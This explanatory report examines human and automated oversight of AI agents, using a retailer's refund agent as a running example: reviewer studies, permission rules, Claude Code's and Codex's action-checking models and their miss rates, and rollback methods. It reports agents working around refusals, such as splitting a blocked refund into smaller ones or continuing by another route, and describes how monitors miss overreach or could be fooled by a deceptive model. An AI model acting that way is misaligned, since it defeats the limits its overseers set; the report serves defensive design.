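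Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. The defects varied in difficulty, from one that 8% of participants fixed to one that 75% fixed, so the overall average of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

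Other developers say they rely on the kind of evidence that failed in this experiment. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers often treated passing tests as proof that code was correct, and the agent's plan as a record of what it had done. They skimmed the output for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent when they didn't know a programming library or language, which was also when they were least able to check its work.

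Showing people more about the agent's work doesn't necessarily help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research interface for an agent that browses the web. The interface lists the agent's steps, shows screenshots and asks for approval before irreversible actions.

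In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed.

The researchers later built an interface that listed the requirements of each task and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. In the third study, people judged whether the agent's answers were right, using the old interface for half their tasks and the new one for the other half. They judged 35 of 48 answers correctly (72.9%) with the old interface and 37 of 48 (77.1%) with the new one.

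That small gain came entirely from two right answers that people rejected with the old interface. They caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. These counts are the only ones that fit the published averages. The new interface did help people find errors about 40 seconds faster, but it also made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, from 3.6 to 4.8 on average on a seven-point scale.

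Participants in these studies often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. This is another reason for the retailer's reviewers not to rely on the agent's own explanation.

### Watching and interrupting

A person can also let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong, as pilots do under management by exception. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that users shift toward this approach as they gain experience. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

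Anthropic interprets this as experienced users changing strategy, from approving each step to monitoring the agent. The Decoder, a technology news site, put more weight on how small the rise in interruptions was. Some of the rise may also come from users who have turned prompts off and so have to interrupt to stop an action they could otherwise have refused at the prompt.

The rate at which users interrupt an agent doesn't measure how often they catch a bad action, because they also interrupt for other reasons. When Anthropic had its model classify 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to give the agent missing technical context or a correction, at 32%. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. The data don't show how many harmful actions users anticipated or how many they missed.

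The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work. They gave the agents small tasks that finished quickly and checked the results. When they noticed a problem partway through, some found that correcting the agent didn't get it back on track, and one preferred to stop it and start again with a new prompt.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when people do watch an AI agent. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a box already ticked to share the user's data. Each of 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator performing the other eight. The researchers counted letting a recording play as approval and skipping it as disagreement.

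People avoided ten of the 16 designs more often when overseeing the agent than when working alone. For example, avoidance of the ticked box rose from 33% to 80%. Avoidance stayed at 100% for four designs and fell for the other two, including unnecessary account registration, where it fell from 40% to 25%.

Much of this success is probably due to Operator. When the researchers tested it without an overseer, it avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user at the other five. With an overseer, it avoided the manipulation more than 90% of the time on those 11 designs, and between 25% and 82% of the time on the five, which depended most on the person's judgment.

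People also noticed less when they watched the agent. They reported seeing nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly. Many successes came from people ending a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. This is safe, but at the retailer it would also stop many harmless refunds.

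Speed is a harder limit on watching, because to prevent harm a person must notice the problem, understand it and press stop before the action takes effect. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds and may contain several actions, each of which can finish in a moment. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, last more than 45 minutes, which gives a person time to step in but requires them to pay attention throughout.

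The retailer's 5,000 actions a day average one every 17 seconds around the clock. An employee who sees a wrong refund on the screen can only audit it, because the payment has already gone out. Watching works better for a long series of similar actions. If the agent starts refunding 300 customers the wrong amount for a canceled product, an employee who notices after the tenth payment can prevent the other 290.

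The retailer can make a fast action interruptible by delaying it. For example, it could wait an hour before applying any change to an account's email address. The delay helps only if an employee or the account's owner sees the change during that hour.

An agent can also stop itself. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. This doesn't require anyone to keep watching, but it depends on the model recognizing when it is unsure, and an agent that confidently misreads an order has no reason to ask. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

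### What improves review

No simple change to the approval screen reliably helped people catch more bad actions in these studies. Adding an automated check alongside the reviewer still has the strongest result, but it doesn't make the reviewer any better at catching bad actions. Some evidence supports a few other measures.

Feedback on past mistakes can help people catch later ones. After the first round of programming tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, and the improvement remained after the researchers accounted for differences between tasks. Participants didn't check more often in the second round, but they targeted their checks better. Practice may explain part of the gain, since the study had no comparison group without feedback.

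A recent failure may also make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after the agent visibly failed a task. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

The form of a summary might also affect how many errors people catch. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people caught 65% of wrong answers when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions, and 39% when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps. But people used each design on different tasks, and when the researchers built the list into a full interface, people caught no more errors than before.

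Another approach makes people think before they see the AI's answer. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that such "cognitive forcing" can reduce overreliance on AI advice. The retailer could ask its reviewers to enter the correct refund from the order record before they see the agent's figure. This would have exposed the mistaken $600 refund for a $60 lamp. But the study was about decisions made with AI advice, so its result may not apply to someone approving hundreds of refunds a day.

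Many other ideas remain proposals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that a prompt state whether the action can be undone and how, with stronger warnings when it can't. They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach. After one developer they interviewed refused several of Codex's requests, the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. The developer couldn't tell whether the new route complied with those refusals. At the retailer, an agent that can't get approval for a $400 refund might try to issue a $400 store credit, unless the rejection covers both.

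Tang and colleagues suggest marking on the web page what the agent has read and which options it considered. They also suggest having the agent ask when several choices are reasonable. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest telling people which requirements the tests don't cover. Neither team tested its suggestions. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment in which 48 people preferred to confirm steps during a task instead of only at the end, but this doesn't show that they caught more errors.

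The retailer can measure its own reviewers instead of relying on studies of programmers. It can plant mistaken refunds among the real requests and have software block those payments whatever the reviewer decides. If reviewers stop 60 of 100 planted refunds, their catch rate for that kind of error is probably between 50% and 70%. If they stop 12 of 20, the range is roughly 40% to 80%. The planted refunds should include small errors, such as $90 for the $60 lamp, because testing only $600 mistakes would make the reviewers look better than they are.

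## How can a system refuse an action without asking a person?

Software can refuse an action by applying a fixed rule or by having a second AI model evaluate it. A rule gives the same answer every time but covers only the facts its author thought to include. A model can use the whole conversation but is sometimes wrong about what the user authorized. Claude Code and Codex use both and apply the rules first.

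### Permissions and identity

The simplest way to prevent an action is to withhold the tool for it. If the retailer's agent has no tool for changing email addresses, an impostor can't talk it into changing one. If the agent needs a tool, the retailer has to limit how the agent uses it. *ToolFence* (2026), a proposal for finer permissions, gives the example of a payment tool that takes a recipient and an amount. If a rule permits the tool without restricting its inputs, the model can fill in any recipient.

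Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited three common software packages for building agents: LangChain, LlamaIndex and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All three let developers choose which tools an agent gets, but none checks the values in each call against a fixed rule unless the developer adds that check.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example of such a rule in Cedar, a language for writing permissions. The rule lets only a user named John pay refunds, and only up to a limit. The description sets the limit at "$500 or less", but the rule requires an amount below 500, so it would block a refund of exactly $500. A retailer should test its rules with amounts at, just below and just above the limit, because software applies the rule as written.

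The rule runs outside the model and takes John's identity from his login, so nothing anyone types in the chat can change either. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that companies should treat the model as an untrusted actor, because it can be confidently wrong and doesn't reliably distinguish instructions from data. The retailer's software should likewise take the customer's identity from the login and check that this customer placed the order. Before changing an email address, it can require a code sent to the old address.

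Rules can also require that a value come from a record. In AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, one rule lets an agent transfer money only to an account it looked up earlier in the same session, so the agent can't pay an account number it made up. The retailer could require that refunds go only to a card listed in the order record.

Permissions can also be too narrow. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested models that chose the permissions for each task. In 21% of tasks, RoBERTa-large, a small language model trained for the job, removed at least one permission the task needed. Anthropic's Claude Haiku did so in 11%, but it left more risky permissions in place. A support agent does the same few jobs every day, so the retailer can write the agent's permissions by hand.

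### Forbid, allow, ask

Suppose the retailer forbids refunds to any card that didn't pay for the order and allows refunds of up to $100. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes the usual order for applying such rules. The software checks the rules that forbid an action, then the rules that allow it, and sends any action that neither covers to a person.

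| Refund request | Does a rule forbid it? | Does a rule allow it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 for a lamp, to the card that paid | No | Yes | The software pays |
| $60 for a lamp, to a new card | Yes | Not checked | The software refuses |
| $400 for a coffee machine, to the card that paid | No | No | An employee decides |

The refund to a new card matches both rules, so the order in which the software checks them matters. If it checked the $100 allowance first, it would pay the refund.

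Products differ in whether they check "ask" rules before or after "allow" rules. Docker's *Permissions*, a document from a company that makes software for running programs in isolation, lists the order as deny, allow, ask. Anthropic uses deny, ask, allow in Claude Code. Suppose the retailer adds a rule that an employee must approve any gift card refund. A $40 gift card refund matches both that rule and the $100 allowance, so it would be paid under Docker's order but sent to an employee for approval under Claude Code's.

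Cedar refuses any action that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that allows it. AWS's sample code uses this for an emergency stop. One rule forbids all refunds, so nobody has to find and edit the permissions during a crisis.

### Why a $100 limit needs a total

A limit of $100 per refund doesn't limit the total an agent pays out. If the software refuses a $400 refund, the agent might issue four $100 refunds instead, and the software would allow each one. An agent trying to help the customer may treat the refusal as a problem to solve, so this can happen without an attack.

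The retailer therefore needs limits on totals. If the $100 limit applies to total refunds on each order, the system pays the first $100 and holds the next payment for an employee. It is also useful to cap refunds on an order at what the customer paid for it. That cap would block a $90 refund for a $60 lamp, which the $100 limit would allow.

In an AWS example of a cumulative limit, the software refuses any transfer that would bring the total within five minutes to 3,000. If each transfer is for 1,000, the first two go through and the third is refused. Similar rules can cap the number of transfers or make each approval valid for only one transfer. But these totals cover a single session, and AWS warns that a caller who controls the session's ID can reset a limit by starting a new session. Customers often start new chats, so the retailer should store each customer's total in its own database.

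A daily limit for the whole shop protects against a fault that affects many customers. Suppose refunds normally come to $30,000 a day and the retailer sets a limit of $40,000. If a faulty update makes the agent pay $80 refunds to people who aren't owed anything, the limit stops it after at most 500 of those refunds. The limit also blocks every correct refund for the rest of the day, so the system should alert an employee when it is reached.

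If a rule depends on earlier actions, the software has to keep a record of events, and checks can take longer as the record grows (InfoQ, 2026). Such rules also don't work with AWS's tools for mathematically analyzing what a set of rules permits. Another difficulty is that agents can make several calls at once. If two $100 refund requests arrive together, the software might check both against a total of zero, so it has to count one before it checks the other.

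Many prohibitions don't fit a fixed rule. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security instructions that developers write for Claude Code with the product's built-in controls. An automated count found a matching control for 16.6% of the instructions, but human labels suggest the true share is much lower. The instructions without a match include ones about content, such as "never commit secrets", and ones that depend on meaning. The retailer's instruction "don't refund damage that the customer caused" also depends on meaning.

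### How Claude Code's automated check works

Auto mode is meant to handle decisions that depend on context. Claude Code first applies the user's fixed rules. It then lets through most actions that only read information and most file edits inside the project, and sends nearly everything else to the automated check. Auto mode suspends any user rules that allow almost any command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

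The check receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's instruction file. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for its own action. It also doesn't receive tool results, such as the text of a web page, because these may contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic included both, the check became worse at recognizing overreach. A version that received only tool calls caught the most bad actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

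Leaving out tool results makes a check more likely to miss forbidden actions. At the retailer, the check would receive the customer's complaint about a broken lamp and the agent's call for a $600 refund, but not the order record with the $60 price. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on requests to cancel computing jobs. Even with clear rules about which jobs the agent could cancel, the tested models missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations without access to tool results and 4% with it.

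OpenAI made the opposite choice for Codex, whose reviewing model typically receives tool results and the agent's visible messages. Anthropic has since given its check a few selected facts, such as whether code is going to a public destination. The retailer could similarly have its own software add the order's price and date to each request.

A retailer would also have to change who can authorize an action. Claude Code's check looks for evidence that the user authorized the action, which makes sense when the user is a developer working on their own project. In customer support, the user is the customer, so under the same check a customer who writes "refund me $400" would be authorizing their own refund. The retailer's check would have to use the refund policy to decide what is authorized and treat the customer's messages as claims.

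The check has two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the model reasons through the same information before making a final decision. Most actions pass the filter, so few incur the delay and expense of the second stage.

### What happens after a refusal

When the check blocks an action, it returns a refusal to the agent with a reason, usually the name of the rule the action broke. In Anthropic's original design, the refusal also includes an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block.

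If a check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a task with 100 checked actions has about a one in three chance of at least one false block. A false block doesn't have to ruin the task, because the agent can usually recover by trying something else. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the refusals it received inside OpenAI.

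An agent that keeps trying after a block may also find a harmful action that the check allows. Claude Code therefore pauses auto mode after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session and asks the user to decide. If nobody was there to ask, the March 2026 version ended the run. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent instead keeps working without the blocked action.

The retailer could escalate sooner, since a support conversation involves far fewer actions than a coding session. Its refusal message could also include the agent's next step, such as "this order has reached its refund limit, so pass the case to an employee."

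### Two kinds of error

Anthropic published error rates for both stages in March 2026. It measured false blocks on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee authorized, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
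| Real overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage can only release actions the filter has blocked. It can therefore reduce false blocks but can't catch bad actions the filter missed, and each bad action it releases is a new miss.

The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found those actions because an employee refused them or somebody flagged them later, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. The check may be better or worse at catching such cases.

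In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for the action. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the check's instructions, but every rewrite made the check worse overall.

Whether the reasoning stage is worth having depends on how harmful it is to block a harmless action compared with missing a serious error. Suppose the same rates applied to the retailer's 5,000 daily actions, five of which are serious errors. The filter alone would block about 425 harmless actions a day and miss a serious error about every three days. Adding the reasoning stage would reduce the blocked harmless actions to about 20 a day but increase the missed serious errors to nearly one a day.

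If an employee needs two minutes to release each blocked action, the reasoning stage saves about 13.5 hours of work a day and lets through one more serious error every two days. The stage is worth having if a serious error costs less than about 26 hours of an employee's time. A modest overpayment probably costs less than that and a stolen account probably costs more, so the retailer might use both stages for refunds and only the strict filter for email changes. This calculation assumes that employees would recognize the serious errors among the blocked actions, which they often wouldn't.

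### Newer results

Anthropic has since strengthened the check in response to artificial attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote against it. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the attacks were new to Anthropic, so the gain didn't come only from patching known cases.

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test whether hidden instructions in web pages and other content could make agents do harm. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But even with auto mode off, only 0.09% of such attacks succeeded on average against the newest Claude models, so the test shows little about what the check adds.

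OpenAI's figures for Codex are similar. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewing model refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved.

An independent test by Yang and colleagues, published in November 2026, gave much worse results. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 software operations tasks and recorded whether each product's check approved or blocked each action. The checks approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope, and blocked between 10% and 37% of the permitted ones. The researchers found no significant evidence that the checks could distinguish permitted actions from out-of-scope ones.

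The main reason was that the checks didn't know the limits. For example, one request was to delete old files from a range of experiments. The benchmark allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this. In 132 of the 143 actions that went too far, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool result. It is debatable whether the check was wrong to approve such an action, although a careful employee might have asked whose files to delete.

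The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could change, and reran the checks on the same actions. Miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false blocks fell too. When the agents repeated the tasks with that sentence, none tried to go beyond the stated scope in 384 runs. For the retailer, writing down exactly which refunds are allowed may therefore prevent more errors than buying a better check. However, the added sentences came from the benchmark's own answers, and a real refund policy will have gaps.

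Stronger models didn't reliably help, although Trębacz and colleagues report that they did in OpenAI's own tests. When Yang and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 for Claude Code's check, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24. But the model declined all 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer. False blocks on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

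Auto mode began as a research preview for one of Anthropic's business plans. It is now the default for terminal sessions on every plan, but unattended runs still start in Manual mode.

### What rules and models each catch

The two methods fail on different requests, as four cases at the retailer show.

| Case | Fixed rules | A model's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters $90 for a $60 lamp | Block it if a rule compares the refund with the price | May block it if the model receives the price |
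| The agent splits a $400 refund into four | Block it if a rule limits the total | May block it if the model receives the earlier calls |
| The customer mentions having dropped the lamp | Allow the refund, since the amount and card are correct | May block it, since the message rules out a refund |
| An impostor asks for a new email address | Block it if the change needs a code sent to the old address | May allow it, since the request looks ordinary |

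Fixed rules are better when the retailer can define the condition using its own records. They cost almost nothing to run, and an employee can test them in advance. They are less suited to the case of the customer who dropped the lamp, because the relevant fact appears only in a sentence that could be worded in thousands of ways.

Rules are less dependable when they match free text. Anthropic warns that a rule forbidding a command blocks the usual way of writing it but isn't a security boundary around the program. Refunds are easier to control because the amount, order and card are separate fields that software can compare directly.

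### Absolute prohibitions

Some actions should stay blocked even if the user asks for them. One way Claude Code does this is with a deny rule in the software, which blocks matching actions before the check runs. Neither the check nor the user's messages can override the rule. Companies can set such rules centrally so employees can't remove them.

Anthropic also lets companies write "hard deny" rules in ordinary language for the check to apply. The built-in hard deny rule forbids sending private data to outsiders. A user who wants to send it anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Users can clear blocks from "soft deny" rules by giving specific permission. An employee's exceptions can also override a company's soft deny rules, so these rules don't firmly enforce company policy.

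A hard deny rule allows no exceptions, but it works only if the model recognizes the prohibited action. A deny rule in the software doesn't depend on the model's judgment, but it covers only what its author could describe as a pattern. The retailer could use a software rule for "never refund to a card that didn't pay" and a hard deny rule for "never reveal one customer's address to another", because an agent could reveal an address in many different words.

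Instructions given in conversation are weaker than either. If a user tells Claude Code not to publish any code, the check blocks attempts to publish. But the check rereads the conversation each time to find the instruction, so the instruction can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation to save space.

### Should one AI model judge another?

Trębacz and colleagues argue for a separate reviewing model because its job differs from the main agent's. Developers train the main agent to finish tasks, so it may treat a limit as an obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether an action should run, and engineers can test and improve that decision separately. The reviewer also doesn't get tired, unlike the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment, who seemed to.

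However, the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent. In Yang and colleagues' test, each product checked actions with a model from the same company as the agent's, and Qwen Code used the same model for both. If a model misreads the retailer's refund policy, a second copy will probably misread it too. Choosing a different model doesn't remove the problem. Of the nine models the researchers compared on the original requests, the one that best separated permitted from forbidden actions still missed 29% of the forbidden ones and blocked 30% of the permitted ones.

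AWS's advice to treat a model as untrusted also applies to a reviewing model. OpenAI's testers found that its reviewer approved some commands it shouldn't have, and the company doesn't expect this kind of system to offer firm guarantees. Trębacz and colleagues add that such a system isn't a defense against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because that model could make a harmful request look ordinary. Anthropic is somewhat more optimistic because its check ignores the agent's reasoning, so a model that conceals a bad motive can still fail the check if its action breaks a rule.

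A reviewing model is most useful where the alternative is no check, or a person who approves nearly everything. It adds little where a fixed rule would do the job, and it can't help with actions that never reach it. In an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of every 10,000 actions ran inside Codex's preset limits without review. If the retailer's rules approve every refund up to $100 and its model reviews only the rest, the model will never review the $90 refund for a $60 lamp.

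## Which AI actions can be undone afterwards?

A company can fully undo an AI agent's action only if someone notices the error in time, the software has recorded everything the action changed, and nobody outside the company has relied on the result. Changes to the company's own files and databases often meet these conditions. Correcting a mistaken payment usually requires a second payment in the other direction, and the company can't take back a message that a customer has read.

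### Four ways to undo an action

The first method is to save a copy of the data, called a snapshot, before the agent acts and restore it if the agent makes a mistake. Restoring the snapshot can also erase work that other people have done since it was taken. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this on files in which someone had changed a different paragraph after the agent's edit. Restoring the whole file erased the later work in all four trials. Software that removed only the agent's edit preserved the later work in all four. When both edits were on the same line, that software did not change the file.

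If an online retailer restores last night's database to fix one delivery address that an AI agent got wrong, it loses today's orders. It is safer to restore only the address, and only if the field still contains what the agent wrote. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests on a small database, this kind of conditional reversal restored the old value and never overwrote a later change.

Staging stores an agent's changes separately from the real data until someone accepts or discards them. Meanwhile, the agent works as if the changes had taken effect. For example, an agent could rewrite 300 product descriptions overnight for an employee to publish in the morning. If the employee discards them instead, there is nothing to repair. Staging is harder when the agent's next step depends on an outside response, such as a tracking number that a courier only provides after receiving the booking.

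Software can delay an action for a set time, notify someone who might object, and cancel the action if they do. Email programs with an "undo send" button work this way, holding each message for a few seconds. Unlike a staged change, which waits for a decision, a delayed action goes ahead if nobody responds, so the delay has to be longer than people usually take to notice a mistake.

A compensating action offsets an earlier action after it has happened. If the agent has refunded $600 for a $60 lamp, the retailer can charge the customer $540, but both payments stay in the records and the retailer may have to pay a card fee. Waghmare and Sufi distinguish compensation, which leaves a difference that somebody has to accept, from restoration, which brings back the exact earlier state.

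### Reversing a task with several steps

Suppose a customer exchanges a $400 coffee machine for a $450 one. The agent reserves the new machine, adds $400 of store credit to the customer's account and applies the credit to the new order. It then tries to charge the remaining $50, but the bank declines the card.

The software should now undo its steps in reverse order. It takes the credit off the order, removes it from the account and releases the machine. If it tried to remove the credit from the account first, the balance would be zero, because the order has already used the credit.

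*POLAR* (2026) credits this approach, known as the Saga pattern, to a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, by Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), adapts it for AI agents. Their software logs every tool call. When a call fails, the software retries it if the fault looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the job. If neither works, it goes back through the log and runs the action that reverses each step, using logged details such as a booking number. It then tells the agent what it has reversed, so the agent is less likely to tell the customer that the exchange went through.

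A reversal can also fail. Suppose the software takes the credit off the order, but the accounts system goes down before the software can remove the credit from the customer's account. RAC's published procedure stops there and reports the error to the user, so the customer keeps $400 of credit and the machine stays reserved. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that labels such leftover effects "unresolved" and reports them to the operator. The retailer's software could still release the machine, since that doesn't depend on the credit, and ask an employee to deal with the rest.

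Some steps, such as sending an email, have no reverse action. RAC treats a tool without a reverse action as having no side effects, so it could report a complete rollback even though the customer has already received an email confirming the exchange. Atomix avoids this by holding emails until the rest of the task has succeeded. In one test, it released all 500 valid messages and none of the 500 invalid ones. This protection works only if a developer has labeled the action as irreversible.

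The software may be unable to determine whether a step happened. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks in which an outside service completed an action but its confirmation got lost. Agents completed 84% of tasks when the confirmation arrived. When it was lost, they succeeded in only 47% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Simply retrying the action duplicated its effect in 53% of trials, which at the retailer could mean paying a refund twice.

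Three of the test services could recognize a repeated request by its unique number. On those services, agents recovered without creating duplicates whenever they were able to do the task. Sending the number didn't help on services that ignored it. The main test used two small open models, but Sah and colleagues found the same gap between being able to do a task and being able to recover in commercial models.

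Snapshots cause a different problem when a task also affects an outside company. If the retailer restores its database to 9 a.m., the record of a refund paid at 10 a.m. disappears, but the customer keeps the money. The agent might then pay the refund again. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods. Its software restores a snapshot of local files and running programs, then takes compensating actions for the changes it recorded in outside services. This added 1% to 3% to the time agents needed for system and database administration.

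When several agents share the same data, rolling back one agent's task must not undo another's work. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) treats this as an open research problem.

### What the retailer can and can't undo

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration: the software must have recorded the full earlier state, whoever is undoing the action must be able to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. An action that can be undone at first can also become irreversible later, when backups expire or parcels leave the warehouse.

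They call an action "restorable" if it meets their requirements and "compensable" if a known further action reaches an acceptable result at a limited cost. An action is "hard to recover" if recovery needs a person or an outside process, or if the action changes who has access to something. The rest are "irreversible". These labels apply to the retailer as follows.

| Action | Likely label | How to undo it | When that stops working | What may remain |
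|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Compensable | Charge back the excess | The customer disputes the charge or the card no longer works | Fees and an annoyed customer |
| Delivery address change | Restorable | Write back the saved address | The parcel ships | A lost or late parcel |
| Account email change | Hard to recover | Verify the owner, restore the old address and log everyone out | An impostor uses the account | Stolen goods and exposed data |
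| Deleted customer record | Restorable, with a backup | Copy back that one record | The backup expires | Mistakes that staff made without the record |
| Sent message | Irreversible | Send a correction | The customer acts on the first message | Costs the customer has run up |
| Disclosed personal data | Irreversible | Ask the recipient to delete it | The recipient reads or copies it | Knowledge that nobody can recall |

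These labels involve judgment. Waghmare and Sufi labeled 536 tools that agents use, and one of the two researchers later reviewed a sample of 148 with AI help. The reviewer agreed with the original label for only 75 tools and rated most of the others harder to undo. The label can also depend on details that aren't in the tool's name. For example, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a simple form in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. The retailer should therefore test each undo before relying on it.

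Undoing an action doesn't always repair the harm it caused. A retailer can restore an account's old email address in a second, but by then an impostor may have read the owner's order history and bought a laptop with the saved card.

Conversely, some irreversible actions do harm that is cheap to repair. If the agent wrongly promises a $60 refund, the retailer can't unsend the message, but it can pay the $60. When deciding how much freedom to give the agent, the retailer should consider what a mistake would cost after the best available repair.

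### From GoEx to agent-native filesystems

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal, in *GoEX*, to build agents around the ability to undo their actions. They argued that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than to check code before it runs. Their software, GoEx, therefore let the agent act first and gave the user a way to reverse the action.

GoEx could undo a database change either by using a reverse command written by a model or by keeping the change provisional until the user accepted it. Keeping it provisional was slower but came with the database's own guarantees. For calls to outside services, a model proposed a reverse call and GoEx recorded whether it worked, on the philosophy that "we allow the LLM to be wrong at most once." One error may be acceptable for a Slack message, but less so for a large payment.

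GoEx offered "damage confinement" for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. This meant limiting what the agent could reach. If a request mentioned Slack, for example, the agent received the user's Slack credentials but not their bank credentials. Patil and colleagues presented a design and didn't measure how often it recovered from mistakes.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, about AI agents misusing access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness that hadn't been shown to cause harm.

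Among the incidents and attacks where the outcome was known, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to recover from and 31% were easy to fix. These aren't failure rates, because people are more likely to post about a wiped drive than a file they restored in a minute. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where this was known, which suggests that many losses happened because nobody had saved a copy. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project folder, where the usual tools for tracking code changes wouldn't have recorded it.

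The researchers then built YoloFS, a filesystem (the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files). It holds back every change the agent makes until the user accepts it. It also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

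In 11 tests, a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deleted the code. Without YoloFS, Claude Code ran the harmful command in ten tests and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tests. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the job, such as when a script copied a project to a new folder and deleted the original.

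YoloFS still held those three sets of changes for the user to review, but the experiment didn't test whether a user would reject them. A user could approve a long list of changes at the end of a session as quickly as a permission prompt. The test projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made a missing file easy to spot.

On 112 ordinary file tasks, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS as without it (99% and 98%) and needed the user's input an average of 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. Staging can therefore replace some approvals, at least for files. It would not help with the retailer's refunds, which change records at a bank.

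### How often recovery works

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, concludes that researchers study rollback as a mechanism and "almost never as a measured capability." Measurements of rollback do exist for a few systems built since GoEx.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on simulated retail support tasks in which each tool call had a 30% chance of failing. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving unwanted changes behind. Restarting from a saved checkpoint did about as well, with 16 of 30 (53%), while the other methods managed between 0% and 7%. A real shop's tools should fail far less often, so the results are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting a recovery rate.

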